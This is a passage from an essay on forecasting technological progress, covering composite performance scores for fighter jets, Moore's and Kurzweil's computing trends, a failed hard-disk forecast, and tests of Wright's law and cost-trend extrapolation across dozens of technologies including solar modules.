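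The Technium defends the claim of endless progress differently, arguing that when one measure slows down, people start caring about another and plot that instead. Digital cameras gained pixels exponentially until buyers had enough and began to care about low-light performance. People do behave this way, but the argument makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because a forecaster who may change the measure after the fact can always find one that is still rising.

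### Dating an engine by its characteristics

Speed was never all that mattered in an aircraft. In 1973 Arthur Alexander and J. R. Nelson of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that did much of its work for the Air Force, proposed a composite score for turbine engines. Their method was to regress the date of each engine on its characteristics, such as thrust, weight, fuel consumption and turbine temperature. The regression finds the weights b that bring a weighted sum of the characteristics x as close as possible to the true dates:

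date = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

An analyst can then put a new engine's characteristics into the formula and get the year when an engine that good would have been typical. If the formula gives 1965 and the engine appeared in 1960, the engine was five years ahead of its time.

Economists use nearly the same technique, called hedonic regression, to adjust prices for quality. Coccia (2019), in *Technological Parasitism*, notes that the only difference is that hedonic regression predicts a product's price and the RAND method predicts its calendar year. A characteristic therefore gets a large weight in a price regression if buyers pay for it, while the weights in a date regression reflect how the characteristics changed over time, whether or not anyone valued the change.

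Nelson and Timson (1974) added the score, an engine's predicted date, to equations for the cost of turbine engines in *Relating Technology to Acquisition Costs*. The new equations estimated costs better than ones that used only the conventional variables.

A regression for US fighters shows how the weights work. Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006), in *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, fitted one to 19 fighters that first flew before 1960:

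year = 1937.4 + 6.89 × top speed (Mach) + 4.03 × flying hours between failures + 0.0027 × payload (lb) + 0.34 × missile range (miles)

The last term covers only missiles that can hit targets beyond the pilot's sight. The formula gives a date of mid-1954 for a hypothetical fighter that flies at Mach 1.5, runs for one hour between failures, carries 1,000 lb and has no such missiles. The weights also act as exchange rates between characteristics, although no pilot or general chose them. One extra hour between failures counts for as much as an extra Mach 0.58 of speed or about 12 miles of missile range.

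### Testing the scores on fighters

In 1993 Joseph Martino, a specialist in technological forecasting, compared two kinds of composite score, the date regression and a scoring model in which an expert decides how much each characteristic should count. He used 26 US fighters that first flew between 1944 and 1982. Martino had data on 17 characteristics but could use only four in the regression, because he had few aircraft and many of the characteristics rose together. The two scores did about equally well. He slightly preferred the scoring model because it could include more characteristics, although its results depended heavily on the expert's weights.

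Martino fitted his regression to all 26 aircraft, so his comparison was not a hindcast. Inman and colleagues turned it into one by using only the first 19 fighters, the data an analyst would have had at the start of 1960, to predict when each of the next seven would first fly, given its specifications. They dropped the scoring model because they could not find an expert who knew nothing of fighters after 1960.

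Instead, they tested a method based on data envelopment analysis, which needs no fixed weights. It compares each aircraft with blends of existing ones, such as 60% of one and 40% of another. An aircraft counts as state of the art if no blend beats it on every characteristic. When later aircraft overtake it, the size of their lead and the years elapsed give a rate of progress. The figures of Inman and colleagues imply a rate of about 7% a year up to 1959.

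The forecast for a new aircraft is then

year = t + ln(1/φ) / ln(1.07)

where φ is the share of the new aircraft's performance that the best blend of older ones can reach on all four characteristics, and t is the average date of the aircraft in that blend. For the F-15, φ was 0.3 and t was 1956. Progress of 7% a year takes about 18 years to close that gap, so the forecast was 1974. The F-15 first flew in 1972.

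| Fighter | First flight | Regression | Data envelopment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1959 | 1964 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1963 | 1977 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1976 | 1978 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1968 | 1974 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1968 | 1972 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1972 | 1976 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 1975 | 1978 |
| Average error | | 6.4 years | 3.7 years |

The regression explained 94% of the variation in the dates of the first 19 fighters, with a typical error of about three years. On the seven new fighters, its average error was about six years. Data envelopment analysis did clearly better, and in a statistical test the probability of a gap that large arising by chance was under 1%.

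However, a much simpler rule does just as well. The analyst is told that the seven aircraft will appear over the next 22 years, and guessing the midpoint, 1971, for all of them gives an average error of 3.7 years, the same as data envelopment analysis. Knowing the length of the period is a form of hindsight, but so is knowing the specifications of aircraft that nobody had designed yet. Both methods also benefited from Martino's choice of the four characteristics, which he made after looking at all 26 aircraft, including the seven to be forecast. A method with that much help should do better than guessing the same year for every aircraft.

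### When designers change their aims

The regression dated six of the seven fighters four to eight years too early. Measured by the old weights, later fighters were less advanced than the trend up to 1959 had implied, probably because designers had stopped pursuing top speed in favor of other improvements. The F-16 and F-18 were no faster than the F-104, a Mach 2 fighter that first flew in 1954. *A Troubling Past* attributes the later transformations of military aircraft to composite materials, avionics and computers, none of which has its own term in the formula.

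The F-5E was the exception. It flew about five years earlier than the regression predicted and seven years earlier than data envelopment analysis predicted. Martino attributed this to its designers giving up range to achieve good figures on the four characteristics in the score, which did not include range. The F-5E could fly only 120 miles, the shortest range in the comparison. Any composite score rewards this kind of trade, because sacrificing a characteristic it leaves out does not lower the score.

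Adding more characteristics helps only if the forecaster knows which ones will matter. The weights also change with the aircraft included. When Martino fitted the regression to all 26 aircraft, the weight on missile range was about half what it was for the first 19, while the weight on reliability was practically the same. Alexander came to doubt the whole approach. Alexander and Mitchell (1984), in *Measuring Technological Change of Heterogeneous Products*, applied it to milling machines, airliners and turbine engines, and concluded that omitted variables made a product's characteristics an unreliable measure of technological change.

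A composite score can be far off for fighters after 1982. The F-35, which first flew in 2006, has a top speed of Mach 1.6, against about Mach 2.2 for the F-4E of 1967. On the weights from before 1960, the speed difference alone makes the F-35 look four years older than the F-4E. Much of the F-35's advantage lies in its sensors and stealth, the ability to avoid detection by radar. Inman and colleagues suggest adding a measure of radar visibility, but they expect the data to be hard to get because air forces keep it secret.

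## Moore's law and computing power per dollar

Gordon Moore based the best-known index forecast in technology on a count of the components on a chip. He was then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. Counting components requires no weights or expert panel, so it avoids most of the problems that composite scores for fighters had. People have since attached Moore's name to several other trends, which have fared quite differently.

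### What Moore forecast in 1965

*Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965) introduced the original form of Moore's law, which describes growth in the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. Every chip needs a piece of silicon and a package, so adding components makes each component cheaper. But a chip with more components is also more likely to have a defect, and past a certain point the losses from defects outweigh the savings. Moore put the lowest-cost number at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had roughly doubled every year.

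In 1965, Gordon Moore expected the most economical number of components per chip to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. This was a bold extrapolation, because his data covered only six years, starting with a single transistor in 1959, and he extended the trend for another ten.

In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore reported that the most complex chip on his chart for 1975, a 16-kilobit memory, had about 32,000 components, half the number he had forecast ten years earlier. The log error is 0.69, about half the size of Naam's error on solar modules after four years. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of more than 600.

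This score slightly overstates the forecast's accuracy. The forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, but Moore checked it against the most complex chip. He argued that the two are close in complexity because the cost per component rises steeply beyond the cheapest point. The memory chip was also unusually dense, since its design packed components side by side with almost no space between them.

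### The slower rate of 1975

By 1975 Moore expected the doubling to slow, and he worked out why by splitting the index into its causes. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed the growth since 1959 to three factors:

20 (larger chips) × 32 (finer lines) × 100 (cleverer design) = 64,000

The third factor came from wasting less of the chip's surface. Little waste remained, and Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four by reducing it. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, as before. He concluded that by the end of the decade the number of components on a chip would double about every two years.

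The two remaining factors had produced a 640-fold increase in 16 years, which is 9.3 doublings, or one every 21 months. In 1995 Moore said he should have predicted that rate starting immediately, because actual chips had followed it closely. He had instead predicted five more years of annual doubling, because he knew Intel was about to launch denser memories of the same type. Intel never sold them because stray radiation from the packaging could erase their data.

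Moore's 1975 forecast of several million components within ten years was somewhat high. The one-megabit memory chips that reached the market around 1986 held about two million, counting a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. Moore erred because he relied on inside information about the next few products. A simple extrapolation from his own chart would have been more accurate.

The two-year rate has lasted, and Intel's *Press Kit* now defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". The popular figure of 18 months is not Moore's, and he denied ever giving it, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's M1 had 16 billion in 2020, an average of one doubling every 26 months. The pace slowed towards the end of that period, and in 2015 Intel's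 chief executive said that a doubling was taking closer to two and a half years.

Mollick (2006) found the law's reputation as "the only stable ruler" for companies hard to reconcile with a record that includes such a large revision. The revised forecast deserves credit for lasting about 40 years, but chip makers helped by planning around the trend. By the 1990s their US trade association was publishing a roadmap of the line widths the industry should reach and when. An industry that adopts a forecast as its schedule makes the forecast more likely to come true, an advantage that forecasts of world population lacked.

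Moore distrusted long extrapolations. In 1995 he had no idea how manufacturers would get beyond line widths of 0.18 microns, but they were selling 0.13-micron chips by 2001. He also calculated that if chip sales kept growing on trend, they would reach 1% of world output by about 2005, 10% by 2025 and all of it by mid-century. He used this projection to argue that growth had to slow, and it did. Chip sales in 2024 were about $630 billion, just under 0.6% of world output.

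### Speed, energy and price

Moore joked in 1995 that "Moore's law" had come to cover "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. WikiChip lists processor performance and clock frequency among the common misreadings. The confusion is understandable, because transistor counts, clock frequency and performance improved together for decades. When engineers shrank a transistor, they could also lower its voltage, so smaller transistors switched faster without making the chip hotter.

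Dennard scaling, the pattern in which power density stayed constant as transistors shrank, ended around 2005, when voltages could not fall much further without too much current leaking through transistors that were switched off. After that, transistor counts, clock speeds and computing power per dollar no longer rose together.

- **Clock speed** stopped first. Intel's fastest processors went from 200 MHz in 1995 to 3.8 GHz in 2004, a 19-fold rise. Twenty years later the fastest desktop chips briefly reached about 6 GHz.
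- **Energy efficiency** slowed. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that computations per kilowatt hour had doubled about every 19 months until 2000, and about every two and a half years afterwards.
- **Price-performance** slowed as well. The research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 and found that calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. For chips used in machine learning the figure was nearer two years.

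Transistor counts roughly followed Moore's law for another decade after 2004, but clock speeds fell behind almost immediately, so the accuracy of a forecast made that year depended on which of the two the forecaster took the law to describe.

### Kurzweil's longer curve

Ray Kurzweil considered Moore's law one episode in a longer trend. His index is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, in constant dollars. It covers five "paradigms", from the electromechanical tabulators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and discrete transistors to integrated circuits, the paradigm of Moore's law. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, wrote that when one paradigm runs out, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, the pressure to replace it produces the next.

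This is an envelope curve like Stine's for vehicle speeds, and extending it also depends on future inventions. Kurzweil argued that computing is different because handling a bit of information takes very few resources, so the physical limits are far away. That is a fair reason to expect more room for growth than in transport, but not to expect a particular rate.

The rate matters because Kurzweil's curve is doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially:

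y(t) = a · e^(b·e^(ct))

Here a, b and c are constants. The curve bends upward even on a logarithmic axis but, unlike a hyperbola, never reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil described the curve as "perfectly smooth" over 110 years.

The economist William Nordhaus compiled a series of computing costs reaching back to manual calculation. In a 2001 paper, he estimated that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before the Second World War, and that computing power per constant dollar then grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, doubling every 19 months. His series is better described as one large jump in the growth rate than as steady acceleration. Drawing a smooth curve through it would suggest steady acceleration and lead forecasters to expect more. Epoch AI's figures for graphics chips since 2006 point to slower growth than Nordhaus's average for 1940 to 2001.

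### What the money bought

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* forecast that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009. An ordinary processor that year performed less than a tenth of that, but a $379 graphics card reached 2.7 trillion, so the forecast held for work that suits a graphics chip.

The later forecasts were less accurate. The table compares them with the computing power buyers could get, in trillions of calculations per second. It uses the list prices and peak 32-bit speeds of graphics cards, the cheapest computing power on general sale, and adjusts each forecaster's dollars for inflation.

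| Forecast | Target date | Sum | Forecast | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2019 | $4,000 | 20,000 | 150 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | around 2020 | $1,000 | 10,000 | 56 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 2020s | $1,000 | 100 | 104 (in 2025) |

The cards are AMD's Radeon RX 5700 XT (2019) and Nvidia's RTX 3080 (2020) and RTX 5090 (2025). Shops often charged more than list price for the Nvidia cards, so the last two figures overstate the computing power many buyers got per dollar.

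Kurzweil's forecasts were too high by a factor of about 130 for 2019 and about 180 for 2020. Future and Cosmos (2019), a personal blog, estimated the 2019 gap at about a thousandfold, but it used an Apple workstation that cost over $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second, which was poor value. The gap also depends on what counts as a calculation. AI chips do much of their work on 16-bit numbers, at roughly ten times the 32-bit speed. Counting those operations would narrow the 2019 gap, though it would still be more than tenfold.

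The upward bend accounts for most of the error. To go from a trillion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2009 to 20,000 trillion for $4,000 in 2019, computing power per dollar would have to double every ten months, almost twice as fast as Nordhaus's average. Assuming the same growth as before gives a much better forecast. A personal computer in 1999 performed very roughly a billion calculations per second. Growth of 55% a year for 20 years multiplies that by about 6,400, so $4,000 would buy about 26 trillion in 2019, which is too low by a factor of six.

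Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, correctly forecast that cheap machines would perform 100 trillion instructions per second in the 2020s, though his index had also grown faster than exponentially. He and Kurzweil were both trying to predict when hardware as powerful as a human brain would become affordable, but they estimated the brain's power differently. Moravec estimated that a computer needs about a billion instructions per second to match the retina, and multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times larger. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20,000 trillion calculations per second.

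Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 200, and chip prices cannot be used to tell which is more accurate. By Moravec's estimate, a $2,000 graphics card matched the brain in 2025, while by Kurzweil's it still fell far short. AI developers trained their models on thousands of chips at once rather than waiting for cheaper machines, so what AI could do came to depend much more on their budgets than on how much computing power $1,000 buys.

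### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil also used his curves to make outcome forecasts about translating telephones, virtual reality, warfare and the arts. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI forecasting at Oxford, recruited volunteers on the forum LessWrong to check these forecasts. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), nine volunteers working directly with him and a second group working through the site Youtopia rated 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers rated 105 statements.

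| Assessors | Target year | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia group | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Half of the ratings for 2019 were plainly "false". The assessors were unanimous on only five statements. They judged all five false, and several concerned virtual reality.

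Kurzweil's own counts are far higher. He counted 102 of 108 predictions for 2009 as correct in one tally, and 127 of 147 in his 2010 essay. The 127 consist of 115 he judged entirely correct and 12 he judged "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two.

Part of the gap comes from how he interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried iPods in their pockets and on their belts. He had also predicted that a typical person would have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their body. He got close to a dozen by counting the devices on a desk, including the printer, and added that counting each core of a multi-core processor would soon bring the total above a dozen.

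The totals also depend on how assessors divide the text into predictions, which is why they have counted 108, 147 or 172 in the same book. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first claim false and the second true, so a forecast that was wrong overall scored 50%.

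Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, since these were not yes-or-no questions. He was probably right, but chance is a weak benchmark for an informed forecaster. Nobody recorded at the time what other technologists expected, so there is no naive baseline to compare the forecasts with.

Kurzweil's main defence of his missed forecasts is that they were merely early. He had forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one that would start work in 2012. By his own figures, IBM's machine was to be nearly eight times as fast as the world's fastest computer in late 2010, so his forecast for 2009 was too high by at least that factor. When computing power grows this quickly, even a short delay means a large shortfall. A three-year error also matters a good deal for timing inventions, which is why Kurzweil had begun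 studying these trends, having seen inventors fail by arriving too early or too late.

The wider claim is that most of the missed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. Armstrong passed this on as a suggestion and did not test it. If it is right, Kurzweil may be consistently ten years early, and in that case the 2019 predictions should hold by 2029. Or he may expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does, and in that case they should hold by 2039. Armstrong proposed checking at both dates. The checks will be lenient, because most of the predictions stay true once they become true, so the score can hardly fall over time. A prediction can also come true late for reasons other than the trend. Most meetings and classes moved online in 2020 because of the pandemic, using technology that had been good enough for years.

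### A hard-disk forecast that failed

Hard disks improved as impressively as chips. According to The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* (2014), the number of bits per square inch rose from 2,000 in 1956 to 100 billion by 2005, which comes to a doubling about every 23 months. Kryder's law is named after Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate.

Kryder and Kim (2009), in *After Hard Drives*, assumed that density would keep growing by 40% a year until 2020. According to PhysOrg's *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), they projected that a two-disk, 2.5-inch drive would then hold more than 14 terabytes (TB) and cost about $40. The paper's abstract gives the capacity as 40 TB. Even at the lower capacity, the drive would cost under $3 per terabyte, compared with about $200 per terabyte for a typical 500-gigabyte drive at the time of the forecast, which cost about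 $100.

By November 2020 hard disks cost about $27 per terabyte, according to storage engineer David Rosenthal's *Storage Media Update* (2020) on DSHR's Blog. The price had fallen about sevenfold since 2009 instead of the forecast seventyfold, so the forecast price was too low by a factor of nine. A two-disk, 2.5-inch drive held 2 TB. The forecast implied a density of about 10 terabits per square inch for 2020, but StorageNewsletter's *Has HDD Areal Density Stalled?* reported about 1.1 for the best drives of 2021. An industry roadmap reported by TechSpot projected only about 2 for 2025.

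Disk prices fell much more slowly after the 2011 floods in Thailand, which damaged disk factories and interrupted the fall in prices but do not explain the later slowdown. Rosenthal attributes it to disk makers reaching the top of the S-curve for their recording method. For about four years before 2020, they had cut costs without making the bits smaller. The replacement method, which heats the disk with a laser while writing, had been "imminent for a decade". He observed that each successive S-curve in disk technology had been slower than the one before, so the envelope curve over them had become S-shaped too.

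The break in this trend is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's account of paradigms. He expected measures such as capacity per unit of cost to keep growing exponentially. A successor technology existed in the laboratory, but it arrived too late to keep the trend going.

Kryder and Kim were nevertheless right in their main forecast, that no rival was likely to undercut hard disks by 2020. They expected flash memory, which cost about ten times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009, to hit its technical limits before 2020. Flash makers got round those limits by stacking memory cells in layers, 176 deep in one 2020 product, and flash prices fell faster than disk prices. But Rosenthal cites a best-case estimate of $85 per terabyte for the new flash, still about three times the price of disk. The price gap in 2009 was so wide that the forecast held despite a large error about flash prices.

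## Tests of cost trends across many technologies

Hard disks and graphics chips are individual cases, and anyone defending or attacking trend extrapolation can choose cases that suit their argument. A fairer test applies the same forecasting rule to every technology with usable records and measures the errors. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and his co-authors at Oxford and the Santa Fe Institute have run several such tests since the early 2010s. They measure progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of a product, such as a watt of solar capacity or a kilogram of synthetic rubber.

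### Two laws of falling cost

The simpler rule extends Moore's law from chips to any product. Cost falls exponentially with time:

C(t) = C₀ · e^(−μt)

Here C₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of decline. If μ is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

Wright's law ties cost to production instead. The engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936, after studying what it cost to build aeroplanes. Cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

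C(x) = B · x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is the cost of the first unit and w is a constant for each product. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

The usual explanation of Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things. If that is right, a government that subsidises solar panels makes them cheaper sooner. Under the generalised Moore's law, the subsidy makes no difference, because cost depends only on the date.

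### Hindcasts on 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested these two laws against four other formulas. The first made cost depend on annual production, as it would if the savings came from bigger factories. The second was Wright's law with a one-year delay. The third combined annual with cumulative production, and the fourth combined cumulative production with time.

The data covered 62 products, including chemicals, memory chips, power plants and beer, each with 10 to 39 consecutive years of cost and production data. For each product, Nagy and colleagues ran hindcasts from successive starting years, refitting every formula each time and forecasting the cost in all later years on record. This produced 37,745 forecast errors.

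They found that the square root of the log error (base 10) grew linearly with lead time, by about 0.025 a year. This means a typical forecast was off by about 10% one year ahead, a factor of about 1.5 ten years ahead and a factor of about three 20 years ahead.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The formula based on annual production did worse at short lead times. The formula combining annual and cumulative production did worse at long lead times, probably because its extra constant let it fit noise. Nagy and colleagues dropped the formula combining time and cumulative production from the ranking because its forecasts were very erratic.

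Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between products as between formulas. Beer, sugar and aluminium were among the easiest products to forecast.

The ranking also overstates how well Wright's law would work in real forecasting. The law predicts cost from cumulative production, and the hindcasts used the production figures that actually followed. A real forecaster would have to predict production too, with some error.

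### Why the two laws nearly coincide

Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, explained in 1979 why the two laws are so hard to tell apart. Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x = X₀ · e^(gt), where X₀ is the starting level. Solving this for t and putting the result into Moore's law gives

C = C₀ · (x / X₀)^(−μ/g)

Moore's law says that a technology's cost falls exponentially over time, at a rate μ. Wright's law says that cost falls as a power of cumulative production, with exponent w. When production grows at a steady percentage rate g, the two laws are equivalent, with w = μ/g, so no cost record can show which is at work.

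Production did grow roughly exponentially for almost all the products Nagy and colleagues studied. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues repeated the check on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), estimating w directly from changes in cost and production. The table compares their estimates with Sahal's ratio for five of them.

| Product | Cost fall per year | Growth of cumulative production per year | μ/g | w, estimated directly | Cost fall per doubling |
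|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 36% | 89% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
| Beer (Japan) | 4% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 4% | 43% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Neoprene rubber | 2% | 1.5% | 1.40 | 1.45 | 63% |

The cost of wind turbines fell faster per year than the cost of neoprene, although the last column shows a much larger fall per doubling for neoprene. Neoprene's figure is high because its cumulative production grew so slowly that a doubling would take about 46 years. The fall per doubling may therefore reflect how fast a market grew more than how well producers learned. Lower costs can also raise production, since a product that gets cheaper sells more. Lafond and colleagues stress that the link between cost and cumulative production is well established but that its causal direction is not.

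Nagy and colleagues had too few cases in which production departed from its exponential trend to distinguish between the two laws. Wars can provide such cases. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of the Second World War which found that extra demand pushed costs down, although a plain exponential trend predicted costs about as well as Wright's law.

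Solar power will eventually provide another test of Moore's law and Wright's law. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 if their capacity kept growing at current rates, so growth has to slow before then. When it does, the two laws will give different forecasts. Moore's law predicts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt hour in 2050, while Wright's law, combined with plausible scenarios for slower growth, predicts $12 to $15.

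### How error grows with lead time

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all the past data, and such a line can miss the latest figure. Solar costs had risen above their trend just before 2009, so the forecast Nagy and colleagues made from that year began with a sudden drop. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest figure instead, using the random walk with drift described earlier:

y_t = y_(t−1) − μ + n_t

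Here y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, and n_t is a random shock whose standard deviation, K, is the technology's volatility. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest y minus τ times the estimated μ. The estimate of μ is the average yearly decrease in y over the last m years, which is the total decrease divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last values of y in that period.

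New shocks are one of two sources of error in the forecast. Each year's shock adds K² to the expected squared error, and because the shocks are independent, τ years of them add τK².

The second is that the estimate of μ is off, because it is an average of only m noisy changes. The expected squared error of such an average is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the estimate by τ, so an error in it grows τ times as large and its square grows τ² times, which adds τ²K²/m. Past shocks caused this error and future shocks cause the other, so the two are independent and their squares add up:

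expected squared log error = K² · A, where A = τ + τ²/m

New shocks cause most of the forecast error until the lead time exceeds m, after which error in the estimated trend causes more. More data reduce the trend error but not the error from new shocks, so A is at least τ even with unlimited data.

Take a forecast five years ahead. With five past yearly changes, A is 5 + 25/5, or 10. With 20 past changes, it is 5 + 25/20, or 6.25. If yearly shocks are about 10%, the typical error is a factor of about 1.37 in the first case and 1.28 in the second. (Because m counts changes, the forecaster needs six and 21 years of data.)

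A short record also makes the forecaster's estimate of the volatility, K, unreliable. If the five years on record happened to be unusually steady, the forecaster will expect errors that are too small. Farmer and Lafond therefore measure errors relative to the estimated volatility, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. This factor is 2 for five past changes and about 1.12 for 20.

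| Lead time (years) | A, 5 past changes | A, 20 past changes | With penalty, 5 changes | With penalty, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.25 | 20 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 30 | 15 | 60 | 16.8 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 | 44.7 |

The penalty doesn't make the central forecast any worse. It widens the range that the forecaster should put around it.

### Checking the formula

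Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They used only six years of data for each forecast so that they could make many, 6,391 in all, with lead times of up to 20 years. The errors grew with lead time much as A predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied.

They traced the excess error to shocks that persist. In their revised model, each shock has a second effect the next year, in the same direction and 0.63 times as large. For long lead times, this multiplies the expected squared error by 1.63² / (1 + 0.63²), or about 1.9. The revised model matched both the average size of the errors and how often large ones occurred.

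That match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 to make the errors fit. When they estimated the persistence from each technology's own record, the average was only about 0.27. They concede that the records are too short to show whether the model is correctly specified. The growth of the errors with lead time is stronger evidence, because a single constant had to fit 20 lead times.

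Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts improved as they used more past data, up to 17 years. This is evidence against fitting only the most recent part of a series, at least for these products. Costs that fell faster were also more volatile, and the size of the yearly shocks grew nearly in proportion to the rate of progress. On average, a cost that fell 10% a year had yearly shocks of about 10%. At lead times beyond 11 years, actual progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though there was little data at that range.

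Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law in the same way. If production grows steadily, the formula for its forecast errors is the same as for Moore's law. Even though they used the actual future production, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at the longest lead times, where they had few forecasts to compare.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then used the method to forecast future solar module prices. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and data on 33 yearly changes showed prices falling about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 works out at about 30 cents per watt, or 34 cents in 2020 dollars. The method gave a two-thirds chance that the price would be between about 16 and 70 cents.

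The actual figure was about 26 cents, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, so the forecast was about 30% too high after ten years. A forecast of no change would have been too high by a factor of 3.5. The forecast did well, but its range was so wide that the actual figure was likely to fall within it. Farmer and Lafond even gave a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

They also estimated when modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and never got cheaper. Their central estimate was 2024, and module prices had fallen below the rival's by 2023. A forecast of electricity costs must also include the rest of the plant. In 2023, the remaining costs, such as mounting, wiring and installation, were between $300 and $900 per kilowatt depending on the country, while the modules cost $260.

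Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar systems would produce electricity for 6 cents per kilowatt hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the average across countries at 9.7 cents in 2022, a figure that reflects investment costs of under $1,000 per kilowatt, typical of large plants. Home systems cost more, so the 2020 forecast was probably too low for most countries.

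The trend in a technology's total cost can mislead when the parts of that cost behave differently, as they do in wind power. Since 1980 the cost of turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer suspect that bigger turbines are cheaper per watt but harder to install. An exponential fitted to the total cost would approach zero. Forecasting the parts separately, as Moore did for chips in 1975, gives $43 per megawatt hour in 2050 and a floor of about $35.

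### Trend models and experts

Most official cost forecasts have come from specialists or large energy models, and their record is a benchmark for trend methods. Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) makes the most direct comparison. It compares forecasts from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys where specialists give a best guess and a range, with forecasts from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. Each forecast used only information available in a given year, at most ten years before 2019, and Meng and colleagues checked it against costs in 2019. They had enough data for six technologies, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation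 methods, lists as nuclear power, onshore wind, offshore wind, solar modules and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that makes hydrogen from water).

The models' central forecasts were closer than the experts' to the 2019 costs for five of the six technologies, and the models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often. The experts' ranges were generally too narrow. Both methods were too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suspect that policies and markets across the energy sector had changed in ways that neither the past data nor the experts reflected.

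The researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, one of the institutes involved. They tested only six technologies, and the six are related. If the same subsidies and falling interest rates affected all of them, the comparison contains fewer than six independent tests.

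In the survey *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts in 2020 expected wind costs in 2050 to be about half of what experts had predicted in 2015, because costs had fallen so much in between.

The large models that climate researchers use overestimated the cost of renewables for years but have improved. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* (2023) attributes their earlier failures to outdated data, a lack of learning curves, and limits that modellers had imposed on deployment and on how far costs could fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 scenarios from 13 such models and found that 85% of the solar scenarios still had higher costs than their forecasts. Several assumed less solar capacity in 2040 than exists today. Most of the gap disappeared once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting costs,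 so much of the models' pessimism came from old price data.

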